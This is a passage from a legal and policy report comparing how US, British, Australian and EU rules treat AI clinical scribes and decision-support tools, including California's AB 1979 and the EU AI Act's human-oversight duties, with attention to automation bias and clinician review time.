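These demonstrations used one model, now several generations old, and can't show how often such differences change a patient's care. Goodman said that would require clinical studies. The article proposed standards for summaries, including stress tests for sycophancy and for small but important errors, and clinical testing before wide release. It also recommended that the FDA state that some prompts make an LLM function as a device even though they only ask for a summary, such as a request to summarise a patient's history "relevant to the risk of heart failure".

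The FDA's revised 2026 guidance does not answer this question. It does not mention LLMs or generative AI, or discuss how a user's prompt might change a product's status. The agency's new leniency towards single risk scores may even have widened the gap. Even if the FDA accepted that the heart-failure prompt turned a summary into a risk assessment, it might still choose not to enforce the rules.

The FDA's recommendation that inputs should not omit material information only partly addresses AI summaries of patient records. It concerns the information on which advice is based, so it is unclear how it applies to a summary that gives no advice.

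Goodman argues that the FDA lacks clear authority over most LLMs that write clinical summaries unless Congress changes the law, so the agency could not have closed the gap through guidance alone. Others think the FDA already regulates too much. *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that treating advanced analytical tools as devices could keep them out of electronic records, where they could combine several streams of a patient's data. That is a real drawback, though it applies more to tools that generate new clinical insights than to tools that shorten existing notes.

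### Which feature turns a scribe into a device

British and Australian regulators have published much more specific advice on scribes than the FDA.

| What the software does | United States | Great Britain | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No FDA example; probably not a device | Not a device | Not a device | Device, in a Swedish preliminary finding |
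| Drafts a summary or letter using the patient's record | Can be exempt | Not a device if it adds no new information | Not a device if it does not decide what is relevant | Not settled |
| Suggests a diagnosis that the clinician did not state | Can be exempt if it lists options and shows their basis | Device | Device, but may not need registration | Device |

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out its position in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026). Whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, as shown by its labelling, instructions and advertising. If an AI scribe adds no clinical suggestions of its own and a clinician reviews its output, it is not a medical device merely because it transcribes a consultation, summarises it, fills in a medication list, suggests billing or diagnostic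 codes for conditions mentioned aloud, or drafts a discharge letter from the record.

An AI scribe becomes a medical device if it offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments, even if it carries a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis. Marketing alone can also make a scribe a device, if the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes.

The MHRA also gives the example of an agent that files its own transcripts without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. It counts this agent as a medical device, but does not say whether a scribe that filed unreviewed notes and ordered nothing would be one.

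The MHRA defends its approach by comparing an AI scribe to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may help the experts make decisions, but writing it is documentation. The comparison works fairly well for a consultation, because the doctor was there and can check the note against memory. It works less well for a discharge letter drafted partly from old records the doctor may never have read.

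The Royal College of Physicians rejects the distinction. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, it argues that scribes are "inference machines" because they judge what is important enough to include. It expects clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors, and points out that suppliers previously had to register their products as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS's list of scribe suppliers. However, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, identified 118 scribes on sale to UK clinicians in November 2025, of which only nine were explicitly described as Class I devices.

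Class I would also have added less scrutiny than the dispute suggests. The MHRA requires outside certification only from Class IIa upwards, which for scribes generally means software that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that NHS safety standards also cover software outside device law. In a joint letter with the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England told hospitals that users must review and approve a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. England's health safety investigator has since opened an investigation into scribes, according to *AVT* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mills & Reeve.

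### Australia and the question of relevance

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) uses many of the same examples as the MHRA. Both agencies conclude that software that drafts a discharge summary using the patient's electronic record is not a device, but the TGA adds the condition that the product "does not determine what is relevant" from that record.

Taken literally, that condition excludes almost every useful summary of a long record, because reducing sixty pages to one requires deciding what is relevant. Elsewhere on the same page, the TGA seems more lenient. It classes software as a device if the software selects or prioritises information "to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions", which implies that selection alone may be acceptable. The TGA has identified selecting information as the feature that makes summaries risky, but a developer can't be sure which reading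 the agency would apply.

An AI scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments may still avoid registration in Australia. The TGA exempts decision support software that only makes recommendations to health professionals, does not replace their judgement, does not analyse information from another medical device, and displays how it arrived at its advice. Exempt software is still a device, so its maker must notify the agency and meet the safety and performance requirements. In the United States, software that meets the FDA's four criteria is not legally a device.

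The TGA suspects that some products already do things that bring them under regulation. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* quotes a 2025 report in which the agency wrote that developers describe their scribes as summarising notes, while users say the products frequently propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not identified. The agency has since asked suppliers to provide information voluntarily and was reviewing the answers in July 2026, according to slides by TGA official Harradine (2026), *Software and AI compliance and reforms*. It also plans a systematic review of the decision-support software whose makers have claimed the exemption.

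### The stricter Swedish reading

Under the European Commission's *Decision steps to assist qualification of Medical Device Software (MDSW)*, software qualifies as a medical device only if it goes beyond storage, archiving, communication or simple search, and does so for the benefit of individual patients. An LLM summary would probably pass both tests. It must also have a medical purpose, and experts have disagreed about whether it does. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation, told Medtech Insight in *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn* that one could argue it either way. He thought an EU regulator was unlikely to classify summary tools as devices, because they neither make the diagnosis nor decide the treatment.

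Sweden's Medical Products Agency has since taken a stricter view of at least one scribe. In early 2026 it inspected Tandem Health, whose software listens to consultations and drafts notes for the patient's record. Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026) summarises the preliminary report. The agency tested the product on simulated consultations and concluded that it belonged in Class IIa or higher, although the company had registered it as Class I. The agency reasoned that the software organised and interpreted clinical information as well as transcribing it, and that the company's own risk file listed delayed diagnosis due to misinterpreted information as a possible harm. Most importantly, other clinicians would use the note in later decisions, so it did not matter whether the doctor in the room had already decided on treatment when the software wrote it.

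This reasoning covers colleagues who read the note later, whom the British examples largely leave out. The doctor who held the consultation can correct the note from memory, but a colleague who opens it six months later can't.

Tandem acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in the finding. It obtained Class IIa certification in May 2026, and a rule requiring that certification for every scribe would burden competitors that lack it. The agency has not yet published its final report. Tandem had already accepted that its product was a device, and the dispute was only over its class, so a company that denied any medical purpose could still make Gilbert's argument. The class may also change, because TLV, another Swedish agency, notes that a proposed revision of the EU rules would no longer put such software in Class IIa.

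For now, the difference directly affects Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies. If the Swedish reading is right, a scribe that is not a device in Great Britain could be a Class IIa device in Northern Ireland.

### Independent review of a condensed record

A summary is based on the patient record, so reviewing it independently means reading the record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated general-practice record, more than 70% of a standard ten-minute appointment in the UK.

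Developers can shorten the review by linking each statement in the summary to its source. The doctor can then catch the added "fever" by opening the X-ray report, which mentions only chills and a cough. Links don't help with the omitted penicillin allergy, because the summary has no statement about allergies to link. The doctor could confirm that every line matches the record, yet miss the allergy and prescribe amoxicillin.

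If the summarising software is outside device law, no regulator has checked how often its summaries leave something out.

A doctor without the software might also have missed the letter. In the same study of simulated records, AI summaries were less likely to omit important information than summaries written by clinicians. That is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't make the remaining omissions any easier for a reviewer to spot.

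*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review that also uses an omitted allergy as an example, recommends that summaries identify their source documents and dates and let clinicians verify high-risk items. If a notice states that the software found no allergy information, it could also state that the software did not search the hospital letters.

Such a notice would probably not make a summary a medical device in Britain or Australia, since both regulators treat prompts about missing data as administrative. A better design would find the old reaction in the letters and move it to the top of the page. In Australia, that might count as deciding what is relevant, in which case the developer would have to consider whether the safer product needed approval that the simpler one did not.

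## What do US law and professional rules require of clinicians and hospitals?

Most duties on people who use medical AI come from the states, which license doctors, nurses and hospitals. California has the broadest new law, AB 1979. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### California's AB 1979

The law's main duty falls on hospitals and other health facilities, clinics, group practices and solo doctors' offices. They must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever clinical decision support (CDS) informs a patient's care. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the full text. CDS here means AI whose predictions, recommendations or analysis aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. That includes sepsis alerts, which the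 FDA regulates as devices, and ranked lists of cancer drugs, which can be exempt from device law.

The law also bans organisations from using AI to independently perform a clinical function reserved by law for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. For example, software could not choose and order an antibiotic on its own, or talk a receptionist through changing a patient's insulin dose. Utah, by contrast, has let software renew some prescriptions in a pilot.

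Automated systems for documentation and communication are exempt if their work, such as sending reminders or notices that a record has changed, involves no professional judgement. Software that books appointments or takes payments also falls outside the definition of clinical decision support. Trainees working towards a licence may use AI as part of a supervised course.

It is unclear whether the law covers an AI summary of a patient's record. Selecting what to include could count as analysis that aids a diagnosis. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a letter opposing the bill for the California Hospital Association, Farouk (2026) argued that the definitions in an earlier draft already covered a discharge summary written by an ambient scribe. A hospital could argue that a summary is only documentation, but that defence works only if writing one takes no professional judgement, and a doctor who summarises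 a long record by hand does use judgement.

Enforcement is weakest against hospitals, because the law sets no fine for a hospital or clinic. The Medical Board of California, or its osteopathic counterpart, has jurisdiction over violations by physicians. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant board can ask a court for an injunction.

Hospitals may still face lawsuits for breaching AB 1979. The Assembly Committee on Health's bill analysis, *AB 1979* (2026), notes that California's Unfair Competition Law allows claims over any unlawful business practice. A breach would arguably qualify. But lawmakers deleted a sentence that expressly classed violations as unfair competition, and a hospital would probably cite that deletion in its defence.

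### What lawmakers took out

Earlier drafts demanded much more of hospitals.

| Version of AB 1979 (2026) | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| March 19 | No AI for any activity that requires a clinician's professional judgement |
| April 9 | No AI that replaces professional judgement |
| April 23 | Hospitals must ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on CDS, and that a clinician exercises independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on it |
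| June 17 | The clinician only has to "retain the ability" to exercise judgement |
| July 2 | Hospitals only have to take reasonable steps, and the "solely" test goes. A ban on AI independently performing licensed functions comes in |
| September 30 (final) | The same duty and ban, without the July draft's penalties for hospitals and clinics |

The California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, opposed the idea of clinicians signing off on AI's decisions. According to the Assembly Committee on Health, the union wanted a "human in command", meaning the clinician makes the decision in the first place. The March draft came close to that, and covered assessing patients, teaching them about their condition and handing them over to a colleague.

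Doctors' groups thought this went too far. The California Medical Association objected that the bill would effectively prohibit AI in core clinical work, even under a physician's direct supervision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) proposed the "solely" test in April to address such objections. According to the California Assembly's floor analysis, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the April text still required hospitals to ensure that clinicians exercised judgement when approving a decision.

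Hospitals then objected to the word "ensure". Farouk argued that the bill would make a hospital legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. This is a fair point about a doctor's thinking but less persuasive about the conditions of review, because the hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees, which software they use and whether a single click can approve a whole batch of drafts. Requiring hospitals to provide adequate conditions for review would have answered the objection without dropping the requirement to exercise judgement.

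The Senate's amendments moved the bill towards the hospitals' position. The official digests collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that its wording changed from exercising judgement to retaining the ability to exercise it. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the deletion of the "solely" test among the later changes. The California Hospital Association had gone from opposed to neutral by the end, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026).

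*Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, makes the law sound stricter than it is. It describes a duty to take reasonable steps so that a provider "exercises" independent judgement. It also classes violations as unprofessional conduct, a term that does not appear in the new section. A hospital that follows the alert will meet the law's requirements, but a patient's lawyer who relies on it may overstate them.

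### Bulk approval and review time

AB 1979 does not set a minimum review time, limit how many outputs a clinician may approve at once or specify what evidence of review a hospital must keep. Suppose the doctor in the penicillin case works at a California clinic in 2027. The clinic allows two minutes to read the summary and the antibiotic recommendation, and one button approves both. The doctor is free to open the hospital letter or ask about allergies, so the clinic would argue that the doctor retains the ability to exercise judgement.

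A patient or regulator could respond that a clinician's ability to review AI output depends on having enough time. The Assembly Committee on Health wrote that time pressure can limit a clinician's "practical ability" to assess what an AI system provides, and California courts sometimes use committee analyses to interpret an ambiguous statute. On this view, a clinician with two minutes to review sixty pages is not able to assess them. The clinic would point to the June amendment, which removed the requirement that clinicians exercise judgement at the moment of approval. I expect the clinic would win if the clinician had two minutes and lose if the clinician had ten seconds, but no court has decided how much time is enough.

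Bulk approval might also breach the ban on AI independently performing licensed functions. If a doctor approves fifty treatment recommendations with one click, a medical board could argue that the software made all fifty decisions. The law does not define "independently", but the argument is strongest where the doctor never opened the cases. The ban also requires more than reasonable steps to comply, which strengthens the argument.

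Hospitals can also weaken review by punishing clinicians who disagree with the software. Newsom vetoed AB 2575, another 2026 bill, which would have barred retaliation against staff for relying on CDS or declining to rely on it, and limited companies' use of a clinician's failure to override as a legal defence. According to Holland & Knight, he objected that the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence was impractical and that the labour commissioner lacks the expertise to judge clinical care. A hospital that disciplined doctors for justified overrides would still have trouble showing that it took reasonable steps under AB 1979.

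### Patient messages, bias and insurance in California

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires messages that generative AI writes to patients about their health to include a disclaimer that AI generated them and clear instructions for contacting a person (AGORA, *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, 2024). The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about scheduling and billing are exempt.

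AB 3030 does not require the disclaimer if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message. This gives a busy clinic a reason to have doctors review drafts, but also a reason to count a quick glance as a review. The law does not define "read" or "reviewed", or require a record of the review. A patient who receives a message without the disclaimer can't tell whether the doctor wrote it, edited it carefully or approved it after a glance.

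A disclaimer won't necessarily make an unreviewed AI message lawful after AB 1979 takes effect. If software tells a patient to stop a blood thinner before surgery and no clinician reads the message, a disclaimer would satisfy AB 3030. But advising a patient to stop a prescribed drug is ordinarily a job for a licensed professional, so the clinic might breach AB 1979's ban on AI performing licensed functions independently. A reminder to bring a list of medicines, sent with a disclaimer, would comply with both laws.

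SB 503, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1979, addresses errors that a clinician can't detect by reviewing one patient. According to GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers of CDS and the organisations that use it must both make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of harming patients because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Developers must also tell hospitals about those risks, summarise the training data and explain how they evaluated the system. Hospitals must monitor the system regularly and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

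SB 503 is right to give hospitals this duty, since they hold the outcome data that would expose such errors. But the law has no penalty clause of its own, and lawmakers dropped the provisions that would have revealed failures. The July 2025 draft called for outside audits of developers from 2030, according to the California Legislature's analysis *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025). Another legislative analysis shows that by September the bill instead called for compliance reports to the state health department, but the final law requires neither audits nor reports.

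California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, covers insurers' use of AI in deciding whether to pay for care. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management*, the software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not deny, delay or modify care on its own. Only a licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issues can decide that treatment is not medically necessary. The bill was weaker when introduced, and would have required only that a physician supervise the AI tools that inform these decisions, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1120*. AB 1979, by contrast, was weakened in the legislature. It first required judgement, and was changed to preserve only the chance to exercise it.

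The insurance rule is also easier to enforce. Each denial involves a named patient with a reason to complain, and the regulator can ask which professional made the decision. California law allows administrative penalties against insurers that break the rules on these reviews, and the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) notes that a wilful violation of the state's health plan act is a crime. The law sets deadlines for decisions, including 72 hours for urgent requests. But it sets no minimum time for the professional to read the file, so one reviewer could still approve hundreds of AI-suggested denials in a day.

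### Illinois, Texas and Washington

Illinois's law on AI in therapy is the strictest for any single field. HB 1806, which took effect in August 2025, allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative and supplementary work. It bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, communicating therapeutically with clients or detecting their emotions or mental states, even if a therapist checks the output. AI may draft a treatment plan, but only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

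California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, which would have restricted AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supplementary support and required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans. According to Holland & Knight, Governor Newsom vetoed it because its broad definitions would have harmed legitimate clinical tools. Illinois therapists therefore have a specific duty to review AI-drafted treatment plans, while California therapists are subject to the general terms of AB 1979 and their existing professional duties.

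Texas comes closest to requiring a clinician to check everything. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a practitioner may use AI for diagnosis, including treatment suggestions, only if they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell the patient about the use of AI. Civil penalties run from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, depending on intent, and practitioners can lose their licence for repeated violations.

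SB 1188's reference to medical records standards matters because the Texas Medical Board expects records to be complete as well as legible. A note that omits a penicillin allergy the patient mentioned is incomplete, so a doctor who only confirms that each sentence is true has arguably not done the required review. The law sets no minimum time for that review and does not prohibit approving several notes together. It also covers only records that AI created, so a doctor reading an AI summary of a sixty-page record would have to review the summary, but the duty does not clearly extend to the record.

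Under Washington's SB 5395, insurers and benefit managers may not rely solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care when a provider seeks approval in advance, according to *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, a blog post by the email security company Paubox. A licensed or qualified health professional must make the final adverse decision. The AI system must also account for the patient's individual condition and undergo periodic performance reviews. The reviews matter because a tool that wrongly recommended denial in one case out of five would be a problem even if a professional corrected most of the errors. Utah's SB 319 similarly requires professionals to base insurance decisions on their own judgement.

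### Federal law on discriminatory tools, and the threat to state laws

The main federal duty on hospitals that use these tools is to avoid discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include almost every hospital. A 2024 regulation under that section, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and much older methods, such as a paper formula that adjusts a kidney test for race.

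Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The federal health department's civil rights office enforces the rule and can ultimately seek to cut off federal funds. A clinician's review of each output does not satisfy this duty, because the hospital must examine the tool itself. SB 503 partly fills a gap in the rule. Software can discriminate without using race as an input, for example by predicting patients' future costs when the health system has historically spent less on Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such software, but hospitals would not find it by looking for the listed inputs, as the specific duty requires.

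In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 regulation's provisions on gender identity. The ruling left the section on decision tools in place, so hospitals should treat that section as binding unless the department withdraws it. It is unclear how actively the department will enforce it.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also tells the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, threatens to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that keep them, and calls for federal legislation to override state AI laws. The order doesn't repeal any state law or excuse a hospital from following one, because only Congress, a court or a federal agency acting under a valid statute can displace a state law. Newsom signed AB 1979 and SB 503 nine months after the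 order, and Holland & Knight advises companies to prepare for both.

A federal challenge would probably be hardest to win against rules like the one in Texas, because states have long decided who may practise medicine and what doctors must do. SB 503 looks more vulnerable because the executive order criticises a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it could force AI to produce false results, and SB 503 also requires developers to reduce unequal effects. California could reply that reducing these effects can make results more accurate, as when a risk score is corrected for Black patients.

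### What professional bodies expect

Doctors must review AI advice even in states with no AI law, because the standard of care still applies to them. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed person may practise medicine, that doctors may use tools such as AI, and that the ordinary standard of care applies when they do. A doctor must also appropriately examine the patient before prescribing. The board could therefore investigate the doctor who prescribed amoxicillin without asking about allergies, even without AB 1979.

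In 2024, members of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, adopted a report on AI that gives guidance on how to meet that duty. The federation holds that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the decision, and that failing to apply human judgement to an AI output violates the doctor's professional duties. A doctor who follows the AI should be ready to explain why, and one who departs from it should document the reasons.

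These expectations are sensible, but they make overriding the AI slightly more work than accepting its recommendation. Doctors need a reason either way, but they only have to write it down when they disagree. Some busy doctors will accept the recommendation to save time. State boards could avoid this by expecting a short note in both cases whenever the decision is serious.

The federation's report is advice to state boards, so a doctor can't lose a licence just for breaching it. A board could still use it as evidence of what a careful doctor does. Such use can gradually make the advice part of a binding standard, but the board or an expert witness would have to show that doctors in the same circumstances work that way.

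The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance for hospitals in September 2025. It recommends a formal structure for governing AI, openness with patients, data security, ongoing quality checks, risk and bias assessments, staff training, and confidential reporting of safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not fail accreditation merely by ignoring it. The guidance also doesn't specify how long a clinician needs to check a summary.

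Medicare requires participating hospitals to keep complete medical record entries, each authenticated by the person responsible for the service. This applies to notes drafted by an ambient scribe as well as handwritten ones. An electronic signature shows who accepted a note. To show that anyone read it, the hospital would need other evidence, such as how long the note was open or what the doctor changed.

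### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must act | What review it demands | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1979 (from January 2027) | Hospitals, clinics and medical practices | Reasonable steps so that a clinician can exercise independent judgement; no AI performing licensed functions independently | Medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians; injunctions for unlicensed practice; no set fine for hospitals |
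| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and medical practices | A clinician reads and reviews an AI-written clinical message, or the message carries a disclaimer | State licensing enforcement; medical boards for physicians |
| California SB 503 (from January 2027) | Developers, hospitals, clinics and medical practices | Monitoring for biased effects; no check of each output | None in the law itself |
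| California SB 1120 | Health insurers | A physician or other competent professional decides any denial, delay or change based on medical necessity | Administrative penalties; wilful violations by health plans are a crime |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapists and anyone offering therapy | A licensed professional approves AI-drafted treatment plans; some uses banned even with review | Up to $10,000 per violation |
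| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | Review of all records created with AI | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation; possible loss of licence |
| Washington SB 5395 | Insurers and benefit managers | A licensed or qualified professional makes the final adverse decision | State insurance regulation |
| 45 CFR 92.210 (federal) | Providers and insurers that receive federal health funds | Identification of tools with risky inputs and reduction of discrimination; no check of each output | Corrective action; possible loss of federal funds |
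| Federation of State Medical Boards report (advice) | Doctors and state boards | Human judgement on every output; written reasons for departing from AI advice | None directly; a board may use it as evidence of the standard of care |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance (advice) | Hospitals | Governance, monitoring and training; no set procedure for each output | None |

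## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia require?

Of these three jurisdictions, only the European Union has a statute imposing a general duty of human oversight of AI, and that duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028. For now, clinicians in all three work mainly under device law, data protection law and professional codes, most of which predate today's AI.

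| | In force now | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Device law for manufacturers; GDPR limits on automated decisions; national rules for hospitals and professionals | AI Act oversight duties, from December 2, 2027 for emergency triage and other listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 for medical devices |
| United Kingdom | Device law; limits on automated decisions; professional standards; NHS safety standards | A consultation on device rules and a roadmap for reform, both by spring 2027 |
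| Australia | Device law; professional codes of conduct; hospital accreditation standards | A duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies, from December 10, 2026 |

### How EU device law and the AI Act fit together

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sets out what a manufacturer must show before selling a device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Devices in these classes must be assessed before sale by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU government.

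The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use as far as possible, and to consider the training of the intended users and the environment they work in. A company that sells an antibiotic tool for ten-minute appointments should therefore design it for a doctor with little time. The FDA, by contrast, assumes that a clinician making a non-urgent decision has time to review the software's advice. Hospitals' duties come mostly from national law. Germany, for example, allows only people with the necessary training, or knowledge and experience, to use a medical device.

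The AI Act adds further requirements for high-risk systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess that device. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the vast majority of AI devices meet both conditions. Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, generally don't. The Swedish regulator has preliminarily found that Tandem Health's scribe belongs in Class IIa or higher. If that finding stands, the scribe would need outside certification and would also have to meet the AI Act's oversight rules.

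### What Article 14 requires of the software

Article 14 of the AI Act binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Those measures can be features of the software or steps for the hospital to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

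- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions or unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret its output correctly
- decide, in any situation, not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

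The stop button makes sense for software that runs continuously, such as a program that adjusts an insulin pump. It adds little to an AI summary, which is complete before the doctor opens it. A doctor can already disregard a summary or recommendation in nearly all cases, and doing so serves the same purpose.

The requirement that users be able to interpret a system's output is more useful. A sepsis score of 30% could mean a 30% chance of sepsis now, a 30% chance within the next day, or only that the patient ranks in the top third. To meet the requirement, the provider has to make clear to the nurse which meaning applies.

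No clinician could see a fault like the sepsis model's at the bedside, so for such faults providers can meet the requirement on unexpected performance only by telling hospitals what to measure across many patients.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that mention automation bias by name. But it requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of the tendency, and a sentence in the training slides might satisfy a literal reading. The word "effectively" in the article supports a stricter reading, under which a provider would have to show that typical users notice wrong outputs, though the Act does not spell out such a test. Technical standards may eventually settle how much evidence a provider needs, but Taylor Wessing gives their absence as one reason lawmakers postponed the rules.

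Like the US exemption for decision support and California's AB 1979, Article 14 requires only that oversight is possible.

### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

Article 26 requires the deployer to provide an overseer. For most tools, the deployer is the hospital or clinic. A doctor in solo practice is both the deployer and the overseer.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Authority matters where managers press staff to accept the software's advice. A hospital that disciplined doctors for justified overrides would have as much trouble complying with this requirement as with AB 1979.

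"Support" is vaguer, and the Act, like AB 1979, sets no minimum review time. A patient's lawyer could argue that support includes enough time, but the hospital would respond that Article 26 also leaves it free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

That sentence gives the provider's instructions more force than they might seem to have, because deployers must also use the system in line with them. If an antibiotic tool's instructions require the prescriber to ask the patient about allergies before accepting a recommendation, a clinic whose appointments leave no time for the question is departing from them. That is much easier to prove than a lack of support. Because such instructions move responsibility to the clinic, providers have a commercial reason to write them and are tempted to demand checks that nobody has time to do.

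A less prominent duty in Article 26 fits the penicillin case best. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The clinic in that case fed its antibiotic tool a summary that left out the man's allergy. If the clinic chose to connect the summary tool to the antibiotic tool, it arguably controlled the input, and a summary without reliable allergy information is poor input for a prescribing tool. This argument does not depend on how carefully the doctor checked the recommendation. A court might not accept it, though, because lawmakers were probably thinking more of data from skewed populations than of a missing line in one patient's record.

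Deployers must also monitor the system. If it appears to pose a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep any system logs they control for at least six months. If the provider built the system to record acceptances, the logs could show that a doctor accepted fifty recommendations in five minutes. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each country decides how far public bodies can be fined.

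Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to high-risk AI only if the use is listed in Annex III, as emergency triage is. It gives patients no equivalent right when a cancer-detection device analyses their scans.

### The 2028 date, and what could still change it

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2, 2027. During negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, the device industry lobbied for a single set of rules under device law. The European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its requirements would not apply directly. Negotiators rejected that move in the deal of May 7, 2026, which kept medical devices high-risk and gave manufacturers another year to comply.

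The final text kept the delay. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the text as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated July 8, 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates its publication to July 24 and its entry into force to July 27. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, records a 12-month delay for AI in regulated products, to August 2, 2028, and a 16-month delay for the uses listed in Annex III, to December 2, 2027. Emergency triage software can be both a medical device and a listed use, so its makers would be safer planning for the earlier date.

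The 2024 Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers deployers of those systems, so a hospital could have Article 26 duties for a tool launched in September 2028 but not for an older one. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and these may include tools in some public hospitals.

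The Commission also gained the power to limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. It could do so for risk management or technical documentation, which device makers produce anyway. Article 14 would be harder to limit, because the Medical Device Regulation covers errors in use but does not mention automation bias or the ability to override a system's output.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the Medical Device Regulation, COM(2025) 1023, could bring a bigger change. It would make device law the main framework, limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, and handle AI requirements in the ordinary device assessment. The proposal was still pending after the May deal, and Taylor Wessing expects the question that the Omnibus left open to be addressed mainly in this revision.

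If it passes in that form, Article 14's human oversight requirement could return through device law. The AI Act already has a category of products, such as cars and aircraft, for which lawmakers must take the Act's design requirements into account when they write the product rules, and Article 14 is one of those requirements. Article 26 is not among them, and device law mostly regulates manufacturers, so hospitals' duty to assign oversight to competent people with authority and support could disappear unless the final text provides for it.

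The proposal would also put some software in a lower device class, as the Swedish agency TLV has noted for AI scribes. A product that dropped to Class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body, so it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act, even if the Act's treatment of medical devices did not change.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has required organisations that use AI, including hospitals, to take measures towards a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Commission wanted to soften this rule. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, but hospitals should check the rule's amended wording.

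### When a human step is too thin to count

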